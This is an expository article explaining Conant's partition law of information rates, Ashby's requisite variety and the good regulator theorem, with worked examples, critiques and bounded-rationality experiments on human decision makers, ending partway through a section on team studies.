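# Conant's partition law of information rates

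## What the law says and why it holds

Conant's partition law of information rates is an identity in information theory. It applies to any system with an input, an output and some parts in between, as long as probabilities can describe its behavior. The total of how much each variable in the system fluctuates, measured in bits, equals the sum of four amounts. Throughput is the information that gets from the input to the output. Blockage is the information that enters and does not come out. Coordination is the statistical dependence among the parts, and noise is the fluctuation that the input does not account for.

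Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois in Chicago, published the law in 1976, in a paper on the laws of information that govern systems. He had studied under W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) had already argued that a regulator as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. That theorem is much better known than the partition law.

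The law builds on Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, which dealt with one sender and one receiver. In 1954 the psychologist William McGill extended the theory to many variables, and Ashby then worked out how to apply the extended theory to whole systems, in papers published between 1965 and 1970. Klaus Krippendorff, a student of Ashby's, recalls in an online post, *critique of chapter 4*, that he took part in this work in 1962 and 1963. Conant (1981) later collected the papers in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* under the heading of information flows in a system. Conant's first version of the law, in a 1974 paper on hierarchical systems, covered only deterministic systems, whose state follows exactly from the input. It therefore had only three parts, and the 1976 version added noise as the fourth.

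### Entropy, mutual information and rates

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time has about half a bit, because anyone who bets on tails will usually be right. A two-headed coin has none.

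The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference that learning Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result, but makes the wrong call 11% of the time. Before the call, a listener lacks 1 bit of information about the coin. Afterwards, the listener lacks only half a bit, because the call might be wrong. The call therefore carries half a bit of information about the coin. This amount is the mutual information between the coin and the call, which older papers write as T(X:Y). Mutual information is never negative, and the coin gives as much information about the call as the call does about the coin.

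Boettcher and Levis (1981), in *Modeling the Interacting Decision Maker with Bounded Rationality*, calculate an information rate by dividing the entropy of an input symbol by the average time between symbols. A fair coin tossed every two seconds produces half a bit per second. This works because they assume that each symbol is independent of the ones before it. When symbols depend on earlier ones, the rate is the entropy of a long run of symbols divided by the run's length. If a fair coin is tossed once and then looked at every second, each look taken alone has an entropy of 1 bit, but the rate is zero because looks after the first add no information.

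The difference affects measurement but not the proof, because an identity that holds for single values also holds for long runs of values. Dividing both sides by the length of the run gives an identity about rates. The examples below use one step at a time.

### The law and its proof

Call the input E, the internal variables W₁ to Wₙ, and the output Y. Write W for all the internal variables taken together, and S for the whole system, W and Y. The total rate F is the sum of the separate entropies of everything in the system:

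F = H(W₁) + … + H(Wₙ) + H(Y)

The input is not in this sum. The law is then

F = I(E;Y) + I(E;W|Y) + coordination + H(S|E)

with the four parts in the order throughput, blockage, coordination, noise. Louvet, Casey and Levis (1987), in *Experimental Investigation of the Bounded Rationality Constraint*, restate Conant's law in this form, with G in place of F. Blockage, I(E;W|Y), is what the internal variables reveal about the input to someone who has already seen the output.

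The proof takes three steps, and none of them goes beyond the definitions.

1. Coordination is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy H(S). Turn that round and F = coordination + H(S). Krippendorff, in *Information Theory*, a dictionary entry on the subject, puts the same relation in words: the entropy of a system is the sum of the entropies of its parts, less the information transmitted within it.

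2. By the definition of mutual information, H(S) = I(E;S) + H(S|E). Whatever uncertainty there is about the system, learning the input removes some of it, and noise is the name for the rest.

3. What the system reveals about the input splits in two: I(E;S) = I(E;Y) + I(E;W|Y). To see why, look at the output first and the internal variables afterwards. The output brings the uncertainty about the input down from H(E) to H(E|Y). The internal variables bring it down further, from H(E|Y) to H(E|Y,W). The two drops add up to the whole drop.

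Substitute the third line into the second and the second into the first, and the law follows.

None of the four parts can be negative, so each can be treated as a share of the total. The proof requires only a set of variables with a joint probability distribution, any of which may be called the input. It assumes nothing about wires, causes, purposes or good design. The law therefore has no exceptions, but for the same reason it cannot by itself rule out any behavior of a system.

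The names of the four parts are interpretations of the algebra. For example, in Boettcher and Levis's model, the noise term H(S|E) measures a decision maker's random choice among several procedures, and they call it internal decision-making.

### A worked example

In one example, a small machine receives two fair, independent bits as input. Two internal variables copy them, one bit each. The output is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.

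Each of the three variables is a fair bit on its own, so F = 3. The input determines the output, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so throughput is 1. Someone who sees the output knows whether the input bits agree but not what they are. The internal copies resolve this remaining 1 bit of uncertainty, so blockage is 1. Any two of the variables determine the third, so their joint entropy is only 2 bits and coordination is 3 − 2 = 1. Noise is 0 because the input determines all three variables.

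Now suppose a fault flips the output with probability 0.11. The output is still a fair bit, and F is still 3. But the output now carries only about half a bit of information about the input, so throughput falls to about 0.5 and blockage rises to about 1.5. The fault raises the joint entropy to about 2.5 bits, so coordination and noise are each about 0.5.

The table lists these two machines and three more. In all five, the internal variables hold exact copies of the input bits, and only the output differs.

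| Output | F | Throughput | Blockage | Coordination | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive-or | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| exclusive-or, flipped with probability 0.11 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| an unrelated coin toss | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| always 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| both input bits | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The example also shows why coordination has to include the output. Louvet and colleagues describe coordination in words as the amount by which the internal variables interact. The two internal bits of the exclusive-or machine are independent, so if that description is taken literally, coordination would be 0 and the four parts would add up to 2 instead of 3. Boettcher and Levis list the output among the coordinated variables, as the proof requires.

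Boettcher and Levis define blockage as the entropy of the input minus the throughput. This equals Conant's blockage, I(E;W|Y), only if the system takes in the whole input. If a machine reads only one of the two input bits, stores it and passes it on, its F is 2 bits, made up of 1 bit of throughput and 1 of coordination. The unread bit is not blocked in Conant's sense, because it never entered the machine. Subtraction would give 1 bit of blockage, and the parts would then add up to 3 bits, more than the total.

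In the exclusive-or machine, any two of the three variables are independent, and the dependence that the coordination term measures exists only among all three. Krippendorff argues in *critique of chapter 4* that a system of three or more parts can have interactions that no sum of flows between pairs will reproduce. McGill had proposed a measure for such interactions. *Information of Interactions in Complex Systems* deals with misconceptions about it, which spread as several authors reinvented the measure under new names. One difficulty is that it can be positive or negative. The partition law avoids this difficulty because none of its four terms is McGill's measure. But the coordination term is a single number for the whole system, so it doesn't show which parts depend on which.

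### Do the parts compete?

Conant concluded from the law that throughput, selection and coordination compete for a system's resources. A useful system has to let some information through, keep irrelevant information out of its output, and coordinate its parts, and he reasoned that all three draw on the same total.

The idea that blocking information is work was new. Communication engineers had mostly treated lost information as failure. Ashby had gone further than Conant would. The index to Ashby's journal on ashby.info lists a statement that the brain's function is to find complicated ways of stopping information from flowing.

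The four parts compete only if there is a capacity limit, an upper bound on F, which is a further assumption and does not follow from the identity. F is the sum of the four parts, so without a limit it can rise with throughput, as it does in the table, where the machine that passes on both bits has an F of 4. Boettcher and Levis add a limit on the processing rate as a separate constraint, and suggest it as a model of bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited powers of calculation. Louvet and colleagues then set out to test whether people have such a limit.

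The hardware of some machines limits their total entropy. Three binary variables can have at most 3 bits per step, and the exclusive-or machine already runs at that maximum. When the fault adds half a bit of noise, the other parts must therefore fall by a combined half a bit. Throughput and coordination each fall by half a bit, but blockage rises by half a bit, which Conant's moral would not lead one to expect. Blockage rises because the output has become harder to read, not because the machine has become more selective about its input.

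A limit of this kind also doesn't quite support the argument, because it is a sum of separate limits, one per component, and one component cannot use another's spare capacity. For throughput and coordination to compete as Conant described, they must draw on a common pool of capacity, as two programs do when they share a processor. Whether a given system has such a pool depends on how it is built.

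Throughput competes with coordination but also requires it when the output depends on the input only through the internal variables, as in all the machines in the table. The internal variables together must then share at least as much information with the output as the input does. This shared information is part of coordination, so coordination is at least as large as throughput, and each bit of throughput adds at least two bits to F.

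### Subsystems and hierarchy

Coordination can be taken apart further. Sort the variables into subsystems and work out the coordination inside each one. Then treat each subsystem as one big variable and work out the coordination among these. The results add up:

total coordination = coordination within the subsystems + coordination between them

The proof again works by adding and subtracting, this time with the joint entropy of each subsystem. Boettcher and Levis use the split for a decision maker with four subsystems, whose total coordination is the sum of the coordination within each subsystem plus a term for the dependence among the four. The same step works for groups of groups, with any number of levels.

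Conant saw in this a reason why complex systems tend to be hierarchies. If every part has to coordinate with every other, coordination will use up much of the system's limited capacity. Grouping the parts that depend heavily on one another uses less, because most coordination then happens within groups and little information has to pass between them. Herbert Simon had argued in 1962, on other grounds, that complex systems are usually built of loosely joined parts, and Conant's split provides a way to measure how loosely they are joined.

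The mathematics alone does not make the case for hierarchy. Suppose two variables, A₁ and A₂, hold the same random bit, and two others, B₁ and B₂, hold another, independent bit. The total coordination is 2 bits. Grouping the As together and the Bs together puts all of it within the subsystems, while grouping A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂ puts all of it between them. Drawing boundaries around the parts of an existing system therefore does not reduce the total. Reducing it requires building a different system with less dependence in it, which some tasks do not allow. The split is a good way to find where a system divides naturally, but the case for hierarchy also requires that the task divides in roughly the same places and, again, that capacity is short.

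Conant also claimed that, over time, a deterministic system left to itself can lose information but never gain it, since two states may lead to the same next state but one state never leads to two. He added that some systems lose constraint as well, meaning the dependence among their variables. For example, two memory cells that hold the same random bit have 1 bit of dependence between them, and resetting both to zero removes the bit and the dependence. More generally, dependence can't increase among parts that never interact, but it can among parts that do, so not every system loses constraint.

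### How far the numbers can be trusted

If the exclusive-or machine is given a third internal variable that also copies the first input bit, its output and its use of the input stay the same, but F rises from 3 to 4 and coordination from 1 to 2. Describing the three internal variables as a single variable with four possible values brings F back down to 3. The law holds for each description. It therefore partitions the activity of a system under a particular list of variables, and someone has to choose that list.

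This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat F as a measure of load or resource use. Boettcher and Levis take their variables from the steps of a procedure, such as intermediate calculations and comparisons, and state that the coordination inside a procedure depends on its internal variables and on how it is implemented. Two programs that give the same answers can therefore have quite different values of F. Louvet and colleagues, who use F as a stand-in for mental workload, claim only that it may allow comparison between tasks within a specified context. That limited claim seems right, because a change in F is meaningful when the list of variables is fixed, but comparing F across two systems that different people have described in different ways reveals very little.

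A problem with coordination is that it doesn't require any contact between the parts. If two unconnected parts each copy the same input bit, they agree perfectly and coordination is 1 bit. Coordination is also 1 bit if one part copies the input and the other copies the first part. Nothing passes between the parts in the first arrangement, although Conant was willing to say that variables which are not independent are in communication with one another. The two arrangements have the same probability distribution, so no formula based on that distribution can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires forcing one part to a chosen value and seeing whether the other follows.

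Entropy does not measure how hard a computation is. Suppose one machine reads a 200-digit number and reports whether it is even, while another puts the same number through a long scrambling procedure and reports one bit of the result, which is equally often 0 and 1. Throughput is 1 bit for both. The longer procedure does add to the total rate F if its intermediate steps are listed as variables. In a deterministic system, noise is zero and throughput and blockage together cannot exceed the entropy of the input, so once the system has taken in the whole input, every further step that adds to F adds to coordination. But the amount of coordination reflects how many steps there are and how much they vary, not how difficult they were to find. If an enormous table of ready-made answers replaces the procedure, and only the input register and the answer are listed as variables, most of the coordination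 vanishes, though the machine computes the same thing.

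## A regulator that keeps an outcome steady

A thermostat, an autopilot and a person riding a bicycle are all regulators. Each responds to disturbances to keep an outcome nearly constant, whether temperature, course or balance. D denotes the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. Twenty years before the partition law, Ashby proved a limit on how steady any regulator can keep Z.

### The law of requisite variety

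Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D, picks a row, which represents a disturbance. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. R's goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible. Ashby assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so if R always picks the same column, every disturbance produces a different outcome.

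Suppose the table has 12 rows and 3 columns. Each outcome occurs at most once per column, so R can use it to answer at most three rows. Answering all 12 takes at least four different outcomes. With r rows and c columns, the minimum is r/c. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby's slogan for this was "only variety can destroy variety".

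The version in entropies also covers disturbances that are not equally likely and regulators that see them imperfectly. If each fixed response makes the outcome a one-to-one function of the disturbance, then

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The proof takes two lines:

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R), because learning the response cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome.

H(Z|R) = H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R), because once the response is fixed, D and Z determine each other.

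In this version, only information about the disturbance counts. A regulator's response may vary a great deal, but variation unrelated to the disturbance does not count.

Ashby wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. Whether a real situation fits the table is a separate question. According to *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), the law depends heavily on an assumption about how disturbances are counted, and an application is valid only if it meets that assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticizes the traditional examples because in them every action of the environment needs its own reaction. A roof handles light and heavy rain in the same way, so its builder doesn't need a separate response for each. Ashby partly allowed for this. If an outcome can occur up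 to k times in a column, the minimum falls by a further log k. The statement of the law in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) counts only environmental behaviors that require distinct responses.

They also call the law necessary but not sufficient. For example, the reading of a thermometer on a garden wall carries full information about the air temperature, so the bound on H(Z) is zero. But the reading has no effect on the air, so the temperature varies as much as it would without the thermometer.

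In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby recalls noticing, after he had found the law of requisite variety, that it was related to Shannon's tenth theorem. That theorem concerns an observer who sees both the message sent and the message received, and who sends corrections over an extra channel. The corrections can remove nearly all the errors if the channel has enough capacity, but not otherwise. *What is a Systems Approach?* describes Ashby's law as a restatement of this theorem, which seems too strong. Like the theorem, the law implies that too little capacity means failure, but it does not imply that enough capacity makes success possible, because a regulator may have all the information it needs and no means of acting on it.

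### Where the regulator gets its information

In *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, Conant (1969) linked regulation to the information that passes between the regulator and what he called its opponent. He distinguished two ways of getting this information. A cause-controlled regulator observes the disturbance, while an error-controlled regulator observes only the outcome and so responds after an error has occurred.

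Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow. A center in its brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold. They call the first mechanism, error control, primitive and "demonstrably inferior", and cite Conant's proof that it can never make the outcome perfectly steady. Ashby gives the reason in a 1968 journal entry listed on ashby.info, where he writes that the error-controlled regulator conserves information.

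A small example shows why. Let the disturbance D and the response R each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and let the outcome be Z = D − R, plus 4 if the result is negative. At each step, the disturbance moves up by one with probability 0.11, with 3 going back to 0, and otherwise stays the same. A regulator that sees only outcomes can choose its next response by adding the last outcome to its last response, modulo 4. Its response then always equals the previous disturbance, so the outcome is 0 at 89% of steps and 1 at the rest. A single outcome has an entropy of half a bit, compared with 2 bits without regulation.

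This large improvement loses no information, because anyone with the full record of outcomes can add them up in the same way and recover every disturbance. The regulator has rewritten the disturbances as a list of changes, which is shorter because changes are rare. This fits Conant's description of error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the input sequence. If the four disturbances were equally likely and independent from step to step, past disturbances would not help predict the next one, and this regulator could achieve nothing.

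Cause control avoids the limit but needs time to act. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) objects that nobody can build Ashby's perfect regulator, because it would have to counter a disturbance at the moment it occurs. A water bath would have to detect and react to someone approaching with a cold flask. The cow comes close to this only because its skin gets cold before its blood does.

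Given enough warning, a cause-controlled regulator is limited by its channel capacity, and Conant's paper establishes the importance of this limit. Ashby had already concluded that an ecologist or economist dealing with a very large system with a fixed capacity can choose which disturbances to control, but cannot raise the total amount of control through any internal rearrangement.

### Regulation as blockage

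The partition law applies to this arrangement with D as the input, R as the only internal variable and Z as the output, so F = H(R) + H(Z). In this example, the rule is still Z = D − R modulo 4, but the four disturbances are now equally likely and independent from step to step, and the regulator sees each one in time to act.

A regulator that observes all of D sets R equal to D, so the outcome is always 0. One that observes only the high bit of D responds with 0 when D is in the lower pair (0 and 1) and 2 when D is in the upper pair (2 and 3). The outcome is then 0 or 1, each half the time. For comparison, the table includes a regulator that never changes its response and one that picks among the four responses at random, independently of D.

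| Response | H(Z) | F | Throughput | Blockage | Coordination | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| follows the high bit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| equals the disturbance | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| random | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the first three rows F stays at 2 bits, and as regulation improves, throughput falls and blockage rises by the same amount. This happens because, under Ashby's condition on the columns, the response and the outcome together identify the disturbance, so throughput and blockage always add up to H(D). If the regulator also uses no randomness, throughput equals H(Z), and requisite variety limits blockage to at most I(D;R), the information the regulator has about the disturbance.

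Ashby had described regulation in nearly these terms in 1956, when he wrote that a good regulator blocks the flow of variety. He imagined testing two water baths for a day and buying the one whose temperature record gave no information about the disturbances it had met. The outcomes of the random regulator in the last row also give no information about the disturbances, and its blockage is the full 2 bits, but its outcomes are as scattered as with no regulation. Blockage alone therefore measures regulation only when there is no noise, and otherwise H(Z) is needed as well.

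The partition law also separates two kinds of defense that Ashby treated as fundamentally the same. A tortoise's shell passively keeps blows from the tissues. A fencer without armor watches the opponent and parries, so information flows into the eyes and the sword arm, but the blood volume stays normal. The fencer's skill therefore counts as blockage. The tortoise is just as safe, but if the variables include only its responses and tissues, no information enters, so blockage and F are both zero.

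The choice of boundary can also change the labels. Suppose the system is the regulator alone, with R as its output and no internal variables listed. For the regulator that sees everything, F is still 2 bits, but all of it is now throughput. The regulator transmits these 2 bits from the disturbance to the response, and this transmission keeps the disturbance from changing the outcome. Ashby compared these two descriptions of the same device when he remarked that a regulator's capacity for regulation cannot exceed its capacity as a channel.

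### The good regulator theorem

Requisite variety limits the result but doesn't specify how the regulator should respond. Conant and Ashby took up that problem in 1970. They fixed the probabilities of the disturbances and the rule that turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome, and dropped the condition on the columns. (D here corresponds to their S, the events in the regulated system.) A regulator is a set of probabilities for each response given each disturbance, and it is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower H(Z). Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds as a deterministic function of D.

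The proof uses the concavity of entropy. If two outcomes share a fixed amount of probability, the entropy is highest when they share it equally and falls as the split becomes more uneven. Suppose that an optimal regulator responds to a particular disturbance in a way that sometimes leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes to a different outcome z₂. If it instead always gave the response that leads to whichever outcome is more likely overall (or to either one, if they are equally likely), the split would become more uneven and H(Z) would fall. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal.

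In the modulo-4 example, suppose a regulator matches every disturbance except 3, to which it responds with 3 or 2 with equal probability. The outcome is then 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, so its entropy is a little over half a bit. If the regulator always responds to 3 with 3, the entropy falls to zero.

An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each disturbance, though it may choose at random among responses that lead to that outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the response a function of the disturbance.

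Conant and Ashby wrote this before the partition law, but it can be restated in the law's terms using the definitions. If the response is a function of the disturbance, so is the outcome, and the noise term H(R,Z|D) is zero. Suppose the regulator that sees everything also flips a coin at each step, and the flip is part of R but doesn't affect the outcome. Then F rises from 2 bits to 3, the extra bit is all noise, and the outcome is no steadier.

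The simplest optimal regulator does not necessarily have the lowest F, because the theorem removes randomness but not variety that follows a rule. Suppose a door has two bolts, either of which keeps out the wind equally well. A doorkeeper who uses the left bolt in an east wind and the right bolt in a west wind follows a deterministic rule, and so counts as no more complex than one who always uses the left bolt. If the two winds are equally likely, the first doorkeeper's F is one bit higher, and that extra bit is all blockage.

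None of the three results implies the other two. The partition law gives no bound on the outcome without a condition such as Ashby's. Requisite variety gives a bound, but the best available regulator may be far from reaching it, as with the thermometer. Ashby observed in 1956 that the bound is lowest when the response is a determinate function of the disturbance, but this observation concerns only the bound. The 1970 theorem concerns the best regulator itself and does not require the condition on the columns, but it gives no figure for how low H(Z) can go.

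### What the title promises

Conant and Ashby's title claims that every good regulator must be a model, but they knew that "model" was hard to define. They considered a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They conceded that one could make practically any assertion true by adjusting the definitions. They settled on defining a model to mean that the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain the intuition behind this definition, which is that a controller has to behave like a coarse-grained version of the thing it controls in order to predict it.

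The proof shows much less than that. It allows a mapping that sends every disturbance to the same response, so the doorkeeper who always uses the left bolt counts as a model of the wind, even though the bolt carries no information about it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives constant responses as a reason not to read the theorem as a result about models at all. Even a regulator whose response varies need not represent how the disturbances arise. A list that pairs each disturbance with the right response, found by trial and error, satisfies the theorem.

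In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2023) similarly objects that a regulator of the kind the theorem describes need not reconstruct the system's variables internally. He also finds several shortcomings in the proof of the more modest claim. The theorem assumes that the regulator sees the disturbance perfectly. This assumption matters in practice, and later repairs of the theorem relax it.

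The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Virgo and colleagues point out that the paper does not establish its title even on its own terms, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Conant and Ashby state this limit in their comments on the proof.

The paper begins with a set of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit a pheasant, but then measures success by low entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* borrows an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat holds a room at 350°F. This regulator is "good" in the paper's sense because the entropy of the outcome is close to zero. The theorem is therefore about constancy rather than success in general, though this is a smaller problem than the one with "model", since a designer can always add a target to the requirement of steadiness.

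These gaps matter because Conant and Ashby concluded from the theorem that model-making is compulsory rather than optional, and that the brain must model its environment. Neither conclusion follows if a list of responses is enough. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the stronger reading, that a good regulator must contain a model of its system, and disputes only whether this has any bearing on consciousness.

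In *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, the physicist James Crutchfield connects the article to later advances in nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. He presents today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. He also stresses that prediction, mechanistic understanding and design are inherently difficult, for reasons that include chaos and self-organization. The 1970 proof avoids the difficulty of prediction because its regulator is given the disturbance. A regulator that has to act before the disturbance arrives lacks that information, so a model in the ordinary sense would be useful to it.

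## People and robots with limited capacity

The partition law doesn't limit the total rate F, so its four parts trade off against each other only in systems where F is limited. Boettcher and Levis, who worked at MIT on military organizations, assumed that people have such a limit and worked out how people would make decisions under it. Researchers at MIT later looked for the limit in experiments with human subjects, and two roboticists extended the law to machines.

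### A choice among procedures

In Boettcher and Levis's model, a decision maker first assesses a situation and then selects a response, choosing among several fixed procedures at each stage. A radar operator, for example, might assess an approaching aircraft by its distance alone or work out when it will arrive. The decision maker is well trained, repeatedly faces the same kind of task, and does not learn from one input to the next. The variables that count toward F are the intermediate results of every procedure, the choices of procedure, the assessed situation and the response.

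The procedures are deterministic, so anyone who knows the input and the choice of procedures can work out everything else. Noise is therefore just uncertainty about that choice, which in the first stage is H(u), where u is the choice of procedure. Boettcher and Levis call this term "internal decision-making" because the choice is all the model leaves to the operator's discretion. An operator who always uses the same procedure has an H(u) of zero and, in their view, makes no real decision.

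The name fits less well in the second stage, where the choice can depend on the assessed situation. An operator who carefully matches the procedure to each situation has no noise. Tossing a coin between two procedures produces one bit of it. The term measures how unpredictable the choice is, not how much thought goes into it. It also depends on who makes the choice. If a superior officer tosses the coin and sends the result as an order, the order is part of the input, and the same variation is no longer noise.

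Switching between procedures adds coordination. In the model, each variable of an idle procedure stays at a fixed value that it never takes when in use. Its entropy therefore includes the uncertainty about whether the procedure is running, which is H(p) for a procedure that runs a fraction p of the time. If an operator uses two procedures equally often, and each has ten variables, then each of the 20 variables gains 1 bit and the choice of procedure adds 1 more. The bit from the choice is noise, and the other 20 are coordination because all the variables of a procedure switch on and off together.

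Boettcher and Levis interpret these 20 bits as the effort of setting up a procedure before using it. This interpretation works only because they assume that successive choices are independent. An operator who used one procedure all morning and the other all afternoon would switch once a day, but the entropies at a single step would be the same as for an operator who chose independently at each step.

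Louvet and colleagues define blockage as the entropy of the input minus the throughput. This exceeds Conant's blockage by H(E|S), the uncertainty about the input that remains for someone who sees every variable in the system. The two definitions therefore agree only if those variables together determine the input. People sometimes use procedures that skip part of the input. Louvet and colleagues cite a study of an experienced air controller who tended to rank incoming threats by distance and ignore their speed. Their definition would count the unread speeds as blocked information.

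### Decisions under a time limit

If an input arrives every τ seconds and the capacity limit is C bits per second, Boettcher and Levis require that

F/τ ≤ C

An example with 486 possible inputs and an input entropy of 8.9 bits illustrates the sizes of the four parts. The table shows three strategies that each always use the same procedures for the same situation, so noise is zero.

| Strategy | Throughput | Blockage | Coordination | Error rate |
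|---|---|---|---|---|
| most accurate | 1.4 | 7.5 | 114.5 | 23% |
| intermediate | 1.2 | 7.7 | 109.9 | 25% |
| least activity | 0.3 | 8.6 | 102.5 | 38% |

Coordination makes up more than 90% of the total in every row. Throughput and blockage always add up to 8.9 bits, so trading one for the other does not reduce the total. A decision maker who is short of time can reduce the total only by reducing coordination, using procedures with fewer or less variable steps. This competition is narrower than the one Conant described, and most of it takes place within coordination, the term that depends most on how someone lists the variables.

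Suppose the limit is 30 bits per second. The intermediate strategy then needs about 4.0 seconds per input, and the one with the least activity needs about 3.7. Someone who has 3.9 seconds can't use the intermediate strategy every time, but may be able to use it sometimes, depending on how much work switching takes. With less than 3.7 seconds, no strategy fits and the decision maker is overloaded.

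The model therefore predicts that people with plenty of time can do best by sticking to one strategy, while people under pressure may do best by mixing two. When time is short, mixing may also be the only way for someone to satisfice, Herbert Simon and James March's term for aiming only to keep errors below an acceptable level.

In the model, other people can also change a decision maker's load. In one of Boettcher and Levis's examples, two equally likely situations call for different response procedures, so the decision maker keeps switching. A colleague then supplies an extra assessment that always leads to the first procedure. Processing the colleague's message takes work, but it can take less than the switching did, so the added stage can lower F. Boettcher and Levis call the example extreme. The decision maker now gives the same response every time, and would do well only if that response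 suited both situations.

### Looking for the limit

Louvet and colleagues tested for a limit with a simplified air defense game. Each incoming threat appeared on a screen as its distance over its speed, written as a ratio of two-digit numbers. The player had to find the threat that would arrive first, which was the one with the smallest ratio. Only two ratios were visible at a time. The player pressed a key to keep the smaller one, and a new ratio replaced the other until there were no new ratios left. Four threats took three comparisons, and seven took six.

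The 21 players, mostly current or former MIT students, had between 0.75 and 3.5 seconds per comparison, in quarter-second steps. They faced each time limit 24 times with four threats and 24 times with seven. A trial counted as a success only if the player finished in time and chose the right threat.

Most players did about equally well at all the longer time limits, then got rapidly worse as the limits got shorter. Louvet and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each player's results and drew two straight lines, one along the level the curve approaches with ample time and one along its steepest part. They took the intersection of these lines as the player's threshold. The average threshold was 2.21 seconds per comparison (standard deviation 0.70 seconds). It was 2.19 seconds with four threats and 2.23 seconds with seven, a difference well within chance.

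The S-shaped curves explained 98% of the variation on average, compared with 75% for straight lines. This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it may seem, because a success rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so almost any theory in which people do better with more time predicts a curve that flattens at both ends. The S-shaped curve also had three adjustable numbers, one more than a line. Two players had thresholds beyond the longest time tested, up to 4.46 seconds, so their leveling off is an extrapolation.

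The experiment shows that performance drops steeply when players have less than a certain time per comparison. This threshold varies considerably from person to person but stays about the same when the number of comparisons doubles. These results are useful for dividing work among a team, but they would be the same if each comparison simply took a certain time, regardless of the mental process involved. To avoid having to calculate F, Louvet and colleagues designed the game to hold the work per comparison constant and reported thresholds in seconds.

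An experimenter would have to vary the work per comparison to test the limit in bits. If C is fixed, the threshold is F/C, so a procedure with double the F should take twice as long. The game also discouraged players from changing procedures, so it could not test the prediction that people under pressure mix strategies.

### From seconds to bits

*Experimental Design and Evaluation of Bounded Rationality Using Dimensional Analysis* (Jin and Levis, 1989) returned to the same experiment and did calculate F. Louvet's master's thesis, *The bounded rationality constraint* (1988), gives the details of the calculation. Jin and Levis worked with 25 players and replaced the time allowed with the time players actually took. Players given ample time finished early, so rates based on the time allowed would understate how fast they worked.

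The players used different procedures. Ten of them simplified the ratios as soon as they appeared and compared the simplified versions. The other 15 studied the full numbers before reducing them. Jin and Levis call the first group spontaneous and the second systematic, and give these averages for trials with three comparisons:

| Group | F per trial, in bits | Highest rate, in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
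| spontaneous | 212.6 | 45.3 |
| systematic | 257.6 | 86.0 |

By this count, the systematic players had about a fifth more to process and processed it at nearly twice the rate. Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough critical time of 4.7 seconds for the spontaneous group and 3.0 seconds for the systematic group, so the group with the larger F needed less time.

If everyone had the same limit, the procedure with the larger F should have taken more time. Jin and Levis instead assume that each person's limit is constant across tasks but varies between people. Their figures fit this assumption if quicker people tend to choose the more thorough procedure. The figures fit equally well if F is a poor measure of how hard the task is, since a procedure with more listed steps gets a larger F and, for the same time, a higher "capacity". Separating these explanations would require the same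 person to use both procedures, but Jin and Levis compared different people. They cautiously noted that the highest rate is not proportional to F when decision styles differ.

### Teams under pressure

Jin and Levis (1990), in *Effects of Organizational Structure on Performance*, then studied teams in a simulated naval air battle. Each of the 15 teams had two people and a computer that played the third member. In the parallel arrangement, three equals each defended a sector and exchanged information about aircraft where the sectors overlapped. In the hierarchy, two subordinates watched the sky and a supervisor settled any conflict between them.

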